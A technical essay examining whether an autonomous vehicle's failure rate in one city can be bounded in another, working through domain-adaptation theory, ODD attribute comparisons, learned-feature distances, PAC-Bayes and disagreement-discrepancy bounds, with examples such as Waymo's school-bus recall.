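Written rules differ between areas in ways that matter for safety. In Texas, a driver on the opposite roadway of a divided highway may continue past a stopped school bus, but in New York the driver has to stop. A vehicle could have a flawless record of such encounters in Texas and fail in New York.

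Waymo's school-bus recall does not seem to be an example of this, because the failure appears to have come from the software and not from a local rule. In December 2025 Waymo notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, identifies the rule at issue as section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, which requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. However, Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports violations in both Texas and Georgia. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* attributes the problem to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November.

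The case shows how a label can be missing. None of the violations led to a collision, so a log that counted only collisions would have recorded each illegal pass of a school bus as a success. The school district in Austin knew of 20 illegal passes that school year, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt for the investigation.

### Location and local rules as inputs

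A developer can deal with local differences by giving the driving system its location. Suppose one type of scenario requires opposite behaviour in two cities and makes up 2 percent of scenarios in each. A system without location data gets that type wrong in one city or the other, so λ is at least 0.02. If the system receives its GPS position, it can follow each city's rule, and λ can fall to zero.

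But every scenario now includes a position, and no position occurs in both cities, so TV rises to 1 and the density ratio becomes infinite. If the hypotheses in H can depend on position, ½ d_HΔH is also 1, because two of them can agree everywhere in the source city and disagree everywhere in the target city. The bound on the target error is then at least 1 for any λ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly notes that reweighting cannot be used when the source does not cover the target.

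When inputs include location data, covariate shift is true by definition, because no input occurs in both cities and so none can have a different right answer in each. Ben-David and colleagues point out that much the same happens without location data when there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones. The same input then rarely appears in the samples from both cities, so any pattern of right answers is consistent with covariate shift. If a developer claims covariate shift based on such data, the data could not have contradicted the claim.

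*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the term for changed answers also loses its meaning when one area contains inputs that the other lacks. One of the two labelling rules is undefined on those inputs, so the average difference between the rules can take arbitrary values. The paper proposes matching each source input with nearby target inputs and comparing the right answers within each pair. This version is well defined, but estimating it requires labelled samples from both areas. The resulting bound also requires the predictor and the measure of error to be Lipschitz.

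A developer can avoid much of the trade-off by giving the system the local traffic rule as an input instead of the city. San Francisco has junctions where a sign forbids turning right at a red light. If the input is whether turning on red is forbidden at the junction, both values occur in both cities and the density ratio stays finite. If the rule applied at 5 percent of red lights in the source area and nearly all of them in the target area, the ratio for those scenarios would be about 20, and the vehicle's record at the signed junctions would count in the new city. This works only for rules that someone has identified and entered correctly, so it would miss the left-turn custom unless someone had noticed it.

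### Whether traffic law and physics keep the term small

There is a serious argument that the unknown term, λ, matters little in practice. Ben-David and colleagues expect the difference between labelling functions to be small, and they treat λ as negligible in their experiments with product reviews. They reason that one classifier can probably work well for every product category, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for a book as for a blender. Driving seems to vary even less between cities. The laws of motion are the same, most traffic rules are shared, and a competent driver from San Francisco can drive in San Diego without new lessons.

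The human driver example is good evidence that λ is small, at least if H includes programs as capable as that driver. It is much weaker evidence about a particular vehicle, which may have learned habits that happen to work in its home city. The developer needs to know that the vehicle's own conditional failure rates stay the same. Physics does not guarantee this unless the scenario description includes whatever the physics depends on, such as slope and road surface.

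Driving also requires far more precision than sorting reviews, where a λ of 1 percent would hardly matter. If a local rule applies in one driving scenario in 10,000 and the vehicle breaks it dangerously one time in 100, that alone adds one failure per million scenarios, which may be all that society tolerates.

For written law, a developer could support the defence with a line-by-line comparison of the two traffic codes that records how often each difference applies in the target area. If written rules were the only difference between the areas, the total share of affected scenarios would cap the added failure rate. Testing the vehicle in those scenarios could lower the cap. A difference that affects one scenario in 10,000 adds at most 100 failures per million without tests, and at most 0.1 per million if tests show that the vehicle gets the rule wrong no more than once in 1,000 times.

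Recordings of local drivers can provide evidence of customs. They are partly labelled, because they show what people did as well as the situations they faced. The impossibility theorems assume that the learner sees no labels from the target domain, so they don't rule out learning from these responses. A developer could compare how people in the two cities behave in the same type of scenario, such as how long they wait before turning left. This would probably have exposed the left-turn custom, which a comparison of scenario shares misses. Human behaviour is an imperfect guide to right behaviour, though, since human drivers also pass stopped school buses.

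The most direct evidence is the vehicle's conditional failure rates in the cities where it already drives, along with some labelled driving data from the new city. If its failure rate in left turns varied tenfold among the existing cities, the developer would have little reason to assume it would stay the same in a new one.

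## Measuring similarity through ODD attributes or learned features

Two cities have no street in common, so a comparison that used every detail would always put them at the maximum distance. Practical comparisons therefore use a shorter description of each scenario, either a list of ODD attributes, such as road type and rainfall, or a set of features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from a recording. Many different scenarios then share the same description, and the distance between the areas does not reflect whatever the description leaves out.

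### What attribute lists leave out

ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying ODDs, sorts attributes into scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions (such as rainfall and illumination) and dynamic elements (the other traffic and the vehicle itself) (ISO, 2023). According to the standard, no practical ODD definition will cover everything that occurs in a TOD. The concept document for ASAM's *OpenODD*, a machine-readable format for ODDs, adds that an attribute list can never be exhaustive, so an ODD can be complete only relative to the list its author chose. These gaps are acceptable when the list defines where a vehicle may drive, but they are a bigger problem when a developer uses it to argue that a failure rate will carry over to another area.

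For example, an attribute list is unlikely to record whether the driving system trained on a particular street. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares two versions of a planner called DiffusionDrive, one trained on a dataset's original split and the other on a geographic split. In Pittsburgh, the original-split version scored 16.1 points higher than the other at places where one of its training drives had passed within 5 metres in nearly the same direction, but only 2.7 points higher at other places in the city. These are benchmark scores for a research planner, not crash rates, but they show that two junctions with identical attributes can give different results. When a system first enters a new city, it has no training drives at any junction there.

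Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call two ODDs similar if they can generate the same set of outputs, apart from negligible sets of inputs. They deliberately ignore how often each output occurs, so a city that floods every week could count as similar to one that floods once a decade. They also ignore how dangerous each output is, and leave both factors to future work.

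### Why a shorter description shrinks the distance

Let φ be the map that turns a scenario x into its description z, and let B be any set of descriptions. A random scenario's description is in B exactly when the scenario itself is in φ⁻¹(B), the set of scenarios that φ sends to B. In each area, therefore,

P(z ∈ B) = P(x ∈ φ⁻¹(B))

The TV between descriptions is the largest difference in probability over sets of the form φ⁻¹(B). The TV between scenarios is the largest difference over all sets of scenarios. A maximum over fewer sets cannot be larger, so

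TV(descriptions) ≤ TV(scenarios)

The distance between descriptions puts no upper limit on the distance between scenarios. If φ gives every scenario the same description, the distance between descriptions is zero for any two areas. Applying φ also can't increase the largest density ratio, because the ratio for a description is a weighted average of the ratios for the scenarios it covers. In the four-scenario example, merging night crossings and flooded roads cut the largest ratio from 100 to 2 but left TV at 0.10.

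Developers who compare attributes one at a time also ignore how often the attributes occur together. Comparing combinations avoids this, but 20 attributes with four levels each have about 1.1 trillion combinations, far too many to count from recordings.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* proves the corresponding result for the HΔH-divergence and adds that λ cannot decrease, because the predictors that use only the description are a subset of H and the best of them can't beat the best member of H. A shorter description can therefore reduce the divergence, which a developer can measure, while increasing λ, which can't be measured without target labels.

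### Identical features and total failure

Some adaptation methods train a network to produce features with the same distribution in the source and target areas, in the hope that a predictor with low source error will also work in the target area. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, but the predictor is wrong on every target input. The example uses points on a line, and a driving example can have the same structure.

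Suppose a vehicle should slow down only when the road surface is colder than 0°C or hotter than 40°C. Surface temperatures are spread evenly from −20 to 20°C in the source area and from 20 to 60°C in the target area. A program that reads the temperature can follow this rule in both areas, so λ is zero.

Now suppose the network rescales the temperatures so that each area's range runs from 0 to 1:

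| Rescaled temperature | Right behaviour in source | Right behaviour in target |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Slow down | Drive normally |
| Above 0.5 | Drive normally | Slow down |

The rescaled values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both areas, so any measure of distance between them is zero. But a program that receives only the rescaled value is right in one area exactly when it is wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1. If it makes no errors in the source area, it makes an error in every target scenario. The rescaling has raised λ from 0 to 1, and covariate shift no longer holds.

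Zhao and colleagues also consider a map that gives every input the same value. They accept that this failure would usually be noticeable, because a predictor that learns nothing about its input also does badly in the source area. A similarity score computed on its own lacks this safeguard, because computing it doesn't require predicting anything from the features.

Matching features can still help in practice. On one benchmark, a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits has to read digits printed over photographs. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, earlier researchers reached over 55 percent accuracy with source data alone, over 80 percent with unlabelled target data added, and over 95 percent with target labels. In digit experiments by Zhao and colleagues, matching raised target accuracy in fewer than ten iterations. Target accuracy then gradually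 fell while source accuracy kept improving, and a developer without target labels would not have seen the decline.

### When outcomes are more common in one area

The temperature example is artificial, but Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower limit on error. It uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which takes the KL divergence of each of two distributions from their average and then averages the two results. Its square root, d_JS, satisfies the triangle inequality. Let Y be the right answer and Z the features. For any predictor that uses only the features,

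εₛ + εₜ ≥ ½ · (d_JS(Yₛ, Yₜ) − d_JS(Zₛ, Zₜ))²

provided that the right answers are at least as far apart as the features. The proof has three steps:

1. The predictor computes its answers from the features, so the distributions of its answers in the two areas cannot be farther apart than those of the features.
2. In each area, the distance between the predicted answers and the right answers is at most the square root of the error. By the triangle inequality, d_JS(Yₛ, Yₜ) is therefore at most d_JS(Zₛ, Zₜ) + √εₛ + √εₜ.
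3. The square of √εₛ + √εₜ is at most 2(εₛ + εₜ), which gives the result.

Suppose "brake" is the right answer in 10 percent of source scenarios and 20 percent of target scenarios, and the features match perfectly. The formula then gives a combined error of at least 0.007. Using TV in the same argument gives a stronger limit in this case:

εₛ + εₜ ≥ |bₜ − bₛ| − TV(Zₛ, Zₜ)

Here bₛ and bₜ are the shares of scenarios in which braking is right. A program whose inputs have the same distribution in both areas brakes equally often in both, so its error rates in the two areas must add up to at least 0.10.

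The same reasoning applies to a similarity score if the outcome is failure instead of braking. If the features made the two areas in the four-scenario example look identical, any failure rate estimated from the features alone would be the same for both. The estimate's errors for the two areas would add up to at least 100 per million, the difference between the true rates. Two areas can therefore be at distance zero in feature space even though their failure rates differ by a factor of 35.

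A developer can use this result to find faults in a set of features. The target failure rate is unknown before launch, but more common outcomes, such as hard braking by human drivers, appear in recordings. If hard braking is twice as common in the new city while the features have the same distribution, the features are missing something that affects braking. Equal frequencies would not prove that the features are complete. In the temperature example, slowing down is right half the time in both areas, so the lower limit on the sum of the two areas' errors is zero, although the actual sum is 1. Zhao and colleagues note the same gap in their example.

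Training a network to make two areas indistinguishable rewards discarding whatever separates them. The 64-number features that Lu and colleagues used for the DiDi recordings are less suspect because they were trained to reconstruct the surrounding traffic. But a developer who tries many sets of features and reports the smallest distance introduces much the same bias toward similarity.

### The Warwick representativeness interval

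In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues at the University of Warwick present a method for measuring how well a suite of test scenarios represents a TOD. They sort scenarios into categories, each a combination of attributes such as "rain, urban, night". They then compare the shares of scenarios in each category between the suite and the TOD, using the TV and the JS divergence and considering only conditions within the ODD. The same calculation could compare two operating areas.

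The suite's shares are known exactly because its designers can count them. The TOD's shares have to be estimated from a limited number of observations and a prior, which is an initial judgement about how common each category is. If the prior gives category k a share yₖ, and cₖ of the n observations fall in it, the estimated share is

(n₀ · yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n)

The number n₀ is the strength of the prior, measured in imaginary observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range for n₀, such as 5 to 20, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one value. They calculate the distance at both ends of the range, which gives an interval. The prior's weight in the estimate would range from 9 to 29 percent with 50 real observations, which could make the interval wide, but only from 0.3 to 1.2 percent with 1,600.

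The numerical example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues has two levels each of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, giving 32 categories. The suite contains 1,600 synthetic scenarios and deliberately overrepresents difficult ones, for instance by giving adverse weather 1.4 times its usual weight. The TV between the suite and the TOD ranges from 0.0011 to 0.0045, and they conclude that the suite is highly representative.

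This distance is implausibly small for a suite with so many extra difficult scenarios. Adverse weather has a share of 30 percent under the prior but at least 37 percent in the suite, so the TV between the two is at least 0.07. The suite's own counts probably also served as the observations of the TOD. The distance would then be proportional to n₀/(n₀ + 1,600), and the published values for strengths of 5, 10 and 20 fit this pattern almost exactly. If so, the example compares the suite with its own distribution, shifted slightly by the prior. It illustrates the calculation but is not evidence that such a suite is representative.

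The interval also covers only uncertainty about the strength of the prior, not sampling error, which is larger here. Even a random sample of 1,600 scenarios in these 32 categories would typically differ from the true mix by a TV of about 0.05, more than ten times the top of the interval. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the suite and the TOD estimate often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases. They plan to address this in later work.

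The method would still be useful if it used independent observations and allowed for sampling error, because it shows which categories a suite over-represents or under-represents. A suite with a poor score may still be a good one. For example, including extra floods helps a developer estimate how often the vehicle fails in them, though the developer would need to reweight the results before calculating an overall failure rate.

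### When the features are enough

For a similarity claim, features don't have to preserve everything about a scenario. It is enough that scenarios with the same features have the same failure rate in both areas. If rₛ(z) and rₜ(z) are the failure rates among source and target scenarios with features z, the condition is

rₛ(z) = rₜ(z) for every z that occurs in the target area

The bounds for a fixed system then hold with features in place of full scenarios. The smaller distance is a real improvement here because the discarded differences, such as the billboards, did not affect failure rates.

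The condition holds if the discarded details do not affect failure, or if they are equally common in both areas among scenarios with the same features. If neither is true, the bound needs an extra term for the average change in failure rate. For the merged category of night crossings and flooded roads, this term is about 98 failures per million target scenarios. Adding it to the false bound of 5.8 per million gives 104 per million, just above the true rate of 103. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* derives a similar term for learned features and calls it unobservable because calculating it requires target outcomes.

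The paper suggests training the network to reconstruct its input from the features, which should limit the information lost. However, reconstruction error is usually averaged over all scenarios, so a network can ignore water on one road in 10,000 and barely raise the average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) instead trains features for insurance pricing on human drivers' crash records. These features preserve the conditions that affect human drivers' crash risk, but may lose others that affect an autonomous vehicle's.

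A developer can test the condition in cities where the vehicle already drives, for example by predicting failures from the features and then adding the city's name as an input. If the name improves predictions on fresh data, the features omit something relevant. This takes a lot of driving when failures are rare. If the failure rate for a given set of features is one per million in one city and two per million in another, the developer needs about 23 million scenarios with those features in each city for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Near misses are more common, so using them would make the test quicker, provided they have the same causes as crashes.

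Another way is to leave one city out. *Ozone* (2026), which describes a platform for transport research, reports a test of a model trained on two cities and used to predict crash risk in a third. The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen risky case above a randomly chosen safe one. The AUC was 0.86 within a city and 0.79 across cities, which *Ozone* describes as a transfer efficiency of 92 percent. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. AUC also depends only on the ranking of cases, so it could stay the same even if crashes were ten times as common in the third city. A test for a safety case would therefore have to compare predicted and actual failure rates.

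Simulation is a cheaper check. An engineer can keep a scenario's features fixed, vary details that the features omit, such as the slope of the road, and see whether the vehicle starts to fail. This can reveal a missing feature before anyone drives in the new city, but only if the engineer thinks to vary the right detail and the simulator reproduces its effect.

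## What the bounds come to when they are computed

The four-scenario example uses invented figures, but researchers have also computed bounds, or parts of them, on real data, mostly for text or image classifiers.

### Product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues ran the oldest of these trials, using Amazon reviews. A linear classifier predicted whether a review was positive (4 or 5 stars) or negative (1 or 2) from how often the review used 1,600 common words and word pairs. The target was always clothing reviews, and the possible sources were reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware.

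The estimated distance tracked the loss from transfer, though the experiment covers only four source departments. The distance was useless as a limit on the error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, and flipping a coin for every review gives an error of only ½. Ben-David and colleagues say they did not mean these values as numerical substitutes for the true error.

The values also left out λ and the margin for sampling error. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each department, a VC dimension of 1,601 and 95 percent confidence, the margin in the paper's second theorem is about 9.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at that sample size. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews from each department.

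### Twenty-five bounds and two image tasks

In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. In 22 of the 25, at least one term cannot be estimated without target labels, even under covariate shift. Many also contain a distance that nobody can compute for a neural network.

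They then tested four bounds, two from the literature and two that they adapted from it, on two tasks:

- **Digits.** The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Both domains mixed plain handwritten digits with digits printed over photographs, in different proportions.
- **Chest X-rays.** The network had to recognise images with no medical finding. The source was one large collection plus a fifth of a second one, and the target was the rest of the second.

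These conditions are more favorable than a developer could expect. Covariate shift holds by construction, every kind of target image also occurs in the source, and the largest density ratio is about 11 in both tasks. Breitholtz and Johansson also treated every density ratio as known exactly. Even so, all four bounds were initially above 1 on both tasks.

The main cause was the margin for learning from a finite sample. Classical margins depend on the VC dimension, which for a large network is enormous. The four bounds use PAC-Bayes analysis instead, which charges for how far training moved the network and not for everything the network could have learned. It needs two probability distributions over networks. The prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, and the posterior is the result of training. Here each was a cloud of random variations around one set of weights. Without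 any shift between domains, the bound is

average true error ≤ (1/γ) · average observed error + (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

Here KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, m is the number of labelled examples, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Training from random weights moves them so far that KL makes the bound vacuous.

Breitholtz and Johansson reduced KL by splitting the source data. They trained a network for one pass over one part, for example 30 percent, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the source data, but computed the bound only on the part that the prior had not used. All the bounds became much tighter, and some fell below 1.

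The lowest bound contained a term that requires target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied for the purpose of analysis. Importance weighting came close behind and needed no target labels. It multiplies each source error by the density ratio of the image on which it occurred:

Rₜ ≤ (1/γ) · weighted source error + w_max · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

When the domains overlap and the right answers stay the same, the weighted source error equals the target error on average, so the shift adds nothing to the first term. The multiplicative bound of Germain and colleagues multiplies all source errors by the largest ratio, 11, even errors on images that are rarer in the target. The fourth bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the two domains' averages of any function in a class of smooth functions. The MMD between raw images was large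 from the start, and training the network could not reduce it.

The importance-weighting bound still multiplies the margin by the largest ratio. If the KL divergence is 5,000, there are 50,000 source images and γ is ½, the margin is about 0.2 without a shift and 2.2 with a ratio of 11. A guarantee that works within one domain can therefore become vacuous when it is extended to another.

The guarantee also covers the average error over a distribution of networks, not the error of the single network that a developer would install. Because the KL divergence grows during training, the network with the lowest bound was generally not the one with the lowest target error.

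Most of this analysis is unnecessary for a finished vehicle. If the source data weren't used to choose the software, the prior and posterior can be the same and KL is zero. With a largest ratio of 100, no failures, 95 percent confidence and γ = ½, the bound is 600/m, so a claim of one failure per million requires 600 million source scenarios, twice as many as the simpler ratio bound required. PAC-Bayes analysis reduces the penalty for learning from the data that also provide the guarantee, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to measure.

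### Searching for a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from one finished classifier, as a developer would. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error on labelled source data.
2. Train a second classifier, the critic, to give the same answers as the first on source data and different answers on target data. This needs no target labels.
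3. On fresh data, measure how often the two disagree in the target and subtract how often they disagree in the source. The result is the disagreement discrepancy.
4. Add the discrepancy to the source error, plus a margin for sampling error.

The correct labels form a labelling rule, and the classifier's error is how often it disagrees with that rule. The rise in error from source to target therefore equals the discrepancy between the classifier and the correct labels. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, the bound holds, apart from sampling error.

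With two possible answers and no restriction on the critic, the largest discrepancy equals TV. In the four-scenario example, the critic agrees with the vehicle during plain following and disagrees at every night crossing and on every flooded road, which gives a discrepancy of 0.10. Rosenfeld and Garg get smaller values by allowing only critics that are linear functions of the classifier's internal features or of its final outputs. They must then assume that the best critic they find still has a larger discrepancy than the right answers do.

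No one has proved this assumption, and no one could prove it for all shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it on the grounds that the correct labels are not chosen to make a particular classifier fail. If every simple rule that fits the source data implies a low target error, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the true labeling rule is very complicated. They also acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the case for the method rests on how often it has worked.

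They tested it on 11 image datasets, including satellite and medical images, with an allowed failure probability of 1 percent. "Valid" in the table means the true error did not exceed the predicted error.

| Method | Average gap from true error | Valid, ordinary features | Valid, domain-adversarial features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier estimation methods | 0.07–0.11 | 12–30% | 2–18% |
| Critic on internal features | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |
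| Critic on final outputs | 0.15 | 98.9% | 75% |
| Critic on final outputs, no sampling margin | 0.08 | 75.6% | 41.7% |

The critic is much more reliable than the earlier methods, but on ordinary features it overstates the error by 15 or 28 percentage points on average. Domain-adversarial training, which matches features across domains, removes what a critic needs to disagree with the classifier in only one domain. Rosenfeld and Garg could predict from their assumption that the bound would be less reliable for features trained this way.

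An average gap of 0.15 is acceptable for sorting photographs, but in driving it equals 150,000 failures per million scenarios. The sampling margin alone is too large for driving. With a million scenarios from each area and 95 percent confidence, it is 0.0027, or 2,700 failures per million. Reducing it to one failure per million would take about 7.5 trillion scenarios from each area.

Local customs can also break the assumption. If two cities differed only in the left-turn custom described earlier, every critic's discrepancy would be zero, and the bound would not account for the extra failures.

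### A flaw in training the critic

The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so ordinary training methods cannot optimize it directly, and researchers train the critic on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved that the usual surrogates can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two possible answers, even with unlimited data. The computed discrepancy is then too small, and the resulting bound may lie below the true error.

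An ideal critic disagrees with the classifier on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. For K possible answers, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate disagrees only on inputs that are more than 2(K − 1)/K times as common in the target as in the source. This threshold is 1 for two answers, which matches the ideal critic, but 1.8 for ten.

If the vehicle in the four-scenario example chooses among 25 manoeuvres, the threshold is 1.92. Night crossings are 1.90 times as common in the target area as in the source area, which is below the threshold, so the critic agrees with the vehicle there and disagrees only on flooded roads. The measured discrepancy is 0.0099, a tenth of the true maximum.

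The repair is a new loss, −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's answer. It penalises agreement in the target but lets the critic divide the remaining probability among the other answers in any way. Marchant and colleagues proved that a critic that minimises this loss, combined with the standard loss for agreement in the source, also maximises the true discrepancy. The proof assumes unlimited data and unrestricted critics, but the critics used in practice are linear.

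They repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of them. In a harder test, they altered some target images to make the bound fail. When they altered half the images, the new loss gave the largest discrepancy in every case.

The repair does not make the bound fully reliable. When Marchant and colleagues set a small allowed failure probability, as a safety case would need, the bound failed more often than allowed with either loss. Some of the networks had domain-adversarial features, which may explain part of the excess failures.

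### Learners that may refuse

In testable learning with distribution shift, the approach of Klivans and colleagues mentioned earlier, a learner either refuses the target data or gives a guarantee that includes a multiple of λ. They require the learner to accept with high probability when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, so it cannot be safe by always refusing.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs, such as the average of speed × speed × rainfall. It has three steps:

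1. Estimate all moments of the target inputs up to some degree k.
2. Refuse if any of them differs noticeably from the corresponding source moment.
3. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the labelled source data and use its sign as the prediction.

The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If the source and target moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target. The method works for classes in which each member lies between two polynomials that are close together on the source inputs.

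The table lists some results from Klivans and colleagues, for d inputs and an error of ε beyond the λ term. A halfspace is a linear rule that outputs yes on one side of a flat boundary.

| Class | Required source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre | Log-concave, a family that includes the Gaussian | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces, if one is right in both domains | Gaussian | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
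| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or random bits | d to a power of order ℓ⁶/ε² |
| Decision trees of size s | Random bits | d to a power of order log(s/ε) |

The method makes no assumption about the target inputs, which is an advance. But driving data are neither Gaussian nor random bits, and a driving system is far more complicated than any class in the table. The number of moments also soon becomes unmanageable. With 64 numbers per scenario, there are about 700 billion up to degree 10.

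Chandrasekaran and colleagues need much milder assumptions for neural networks, mainly that extreme source inputs are very rare. Their algorithm is fast for networks with one hidden layer of a standard smooth type. For general smooth networks and bounded inputs, the running time is 2 raised to an exponent of order k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. For ten neurons, a depth of 2 and an ε of 0.1, the exponent is about 630, ignoring constants and logarithms.

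Some assumption about the source data seems necessary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without one, a fast algorithm is unlikely even for halfspaces. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for a learner that can query the correct label for inputs it chooses. Engineers can do something similar in simulators and on test tracks by constructing a scenario and judging what the vehicle should do.

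The original definition also allows a learner to refuse after the slightest change, and two cities are never identical. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) therefore requires acceptance whenever TV is at most some tolerance θ. The tolerance weakens the guarantee. For decision trees built from halfspaces, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a target error of at most

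λ + best source error + 4√θ + ε

The third term alone is 0.89 when θ = 0.05, the TV between summer and winter in the earlier example. Keeping that term below one in a million would require a θ of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (November 2026) shows how to build such a learner from an ordinary one and a test of whether a given class of functions can distinguish the two input distributions. This could extend the method to more classes, but the learner would still produce a new predictor, while a developer needs a guarantee for software that already exists. A developer could adopt the format now by fixing a test in advance that either clears a city for launch or rejects it.

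### Whether distance predicts loss across cities

A distance too large to limit the failure rate could still rank cities by difficulty, as it ranked departments in the review experiment. The evidence from outside driving is mixed. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) compares many measures as predictors of how well image classifiers transfer. When only the target domain changed, the Wasserstein distance had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with relative performance. If all pairs counted equally, this would mean that the distance put about 77 percent of them in the right order. The best measure overall reached 0.59, and which other measures did well depended on the set-up.

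A model can do worse on the closer of two domains. *DAUPNet* (2026) measures the distance from everyday photographs to several other kinds of image. Aerial photographs were closer than images of skin lesions, with an MMD of 0.38 against 0.45, yet the model did substantially worse on the aerial photographs. How well distance tracks performance also depends on which distance is used. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) describes a distance between sets of medical images that compares the means and covariances of their features. Replacing it with MMD on the same features gave a correlation with performance that was near zero or had the wrong sign in all but one task.

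Driving models get worse in new cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites earlier tests in which a planner's path error and collision rate both rose substantially in a city where it had not trained. *CityGen* (2026) provides a benchmark with separate training and test cities for perception and planning, so researchers can measure such losses systematically.

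Two results suggest that no single distance between two areas could predict how well a driving system copes with a move between them. *RoCA* (2025) reports that a planner with an added module coped better with a move to a new city than the original planner did, without adapting to that city. A distance computed from the two cities' scenarios would be the same for both planners. The direction of the move matters too. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), simulated drivers trained on the nuPlan dataset left the road more often on Waymo's more varied dataset than drivers trained on Waymo's data did. Drivers trained on Waymo's data left the road less often on nuPlan than nuPlan's own drivers did, although their overall scores fell. Total variation (TV) cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

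The measure of loss can also miss important differences in how a model behaves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tests driving models by editing recorded scenes. Removing a pedestrian changed a common measure of path error by at most 7 centimetres, so that measure could not show whether a model had detected the person. A distance between two operating areas could therefore predict path error perfectly without indicating the risk of hitting pedestrians.

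The same study tested, with predictions registered in advance, whether a diagnosis made in a city that drives on one side of the road held for the same model in a city that drives on the other. A measure based on the time left before hitting a pedestrian ranked the models similarly in both cities, with a correlation of 0.77. The study concludes that a small check can support a ranking of models in a new domain, but not a calibrated value. The check covered only five models, and it measured their behaviour rather than the distance between the cities.

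Jang comes closest to a test with real crashes, using 648 crashes of Waymo vehicles over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas to examine whether a learned measure of similarity between cities helps to predict crash rates. Four cities were too few to answer this. According to a power analysis, about twelve would be needed to detect the measure's advantage.

Comparing every pair of cities doesn't avoid this limit, because twelve cities form 132 ordered pairs but have only twelve crash rates between them. Waymo now operates in 14 cities, so such a test may soon be possible, once it has driven enough miles in the newest ones to estimate their crash rates reliably.

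## Driving in sequence, and software that changes between areas

The bounds treat scenarios as separate draws from an area, and the sampling margins assume that the draws are independent. The bounds also assume that a prediction has no effect on the next input. This can fail in driving, because a vehicle that brakes hard at one junction may reach the next with an impatient driver close behind it. The assumption is reasonable for a program that sorts product reviews, since calling one review positive doesn't change the next.

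### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) study programs that learn to act by copying an expert. The training data contain only situations the expert encountered. Suppose a program chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of those situations. One such error may take a car slightly off the expert's path, where the camera shows views missing from the training data. The program is then more likely to make another error, and the car drifts further.

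A mistake can change the inputs the program sees later, which in effect puts it in a new target domain even within the same city. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow to about T²ε, instead of the Tε expected if mistakes didn't affect later inputs. With 100 steps and an error rate ε of 1 in 100,000 per step, that is 0.1 mistakes per drive instead of 0.001.

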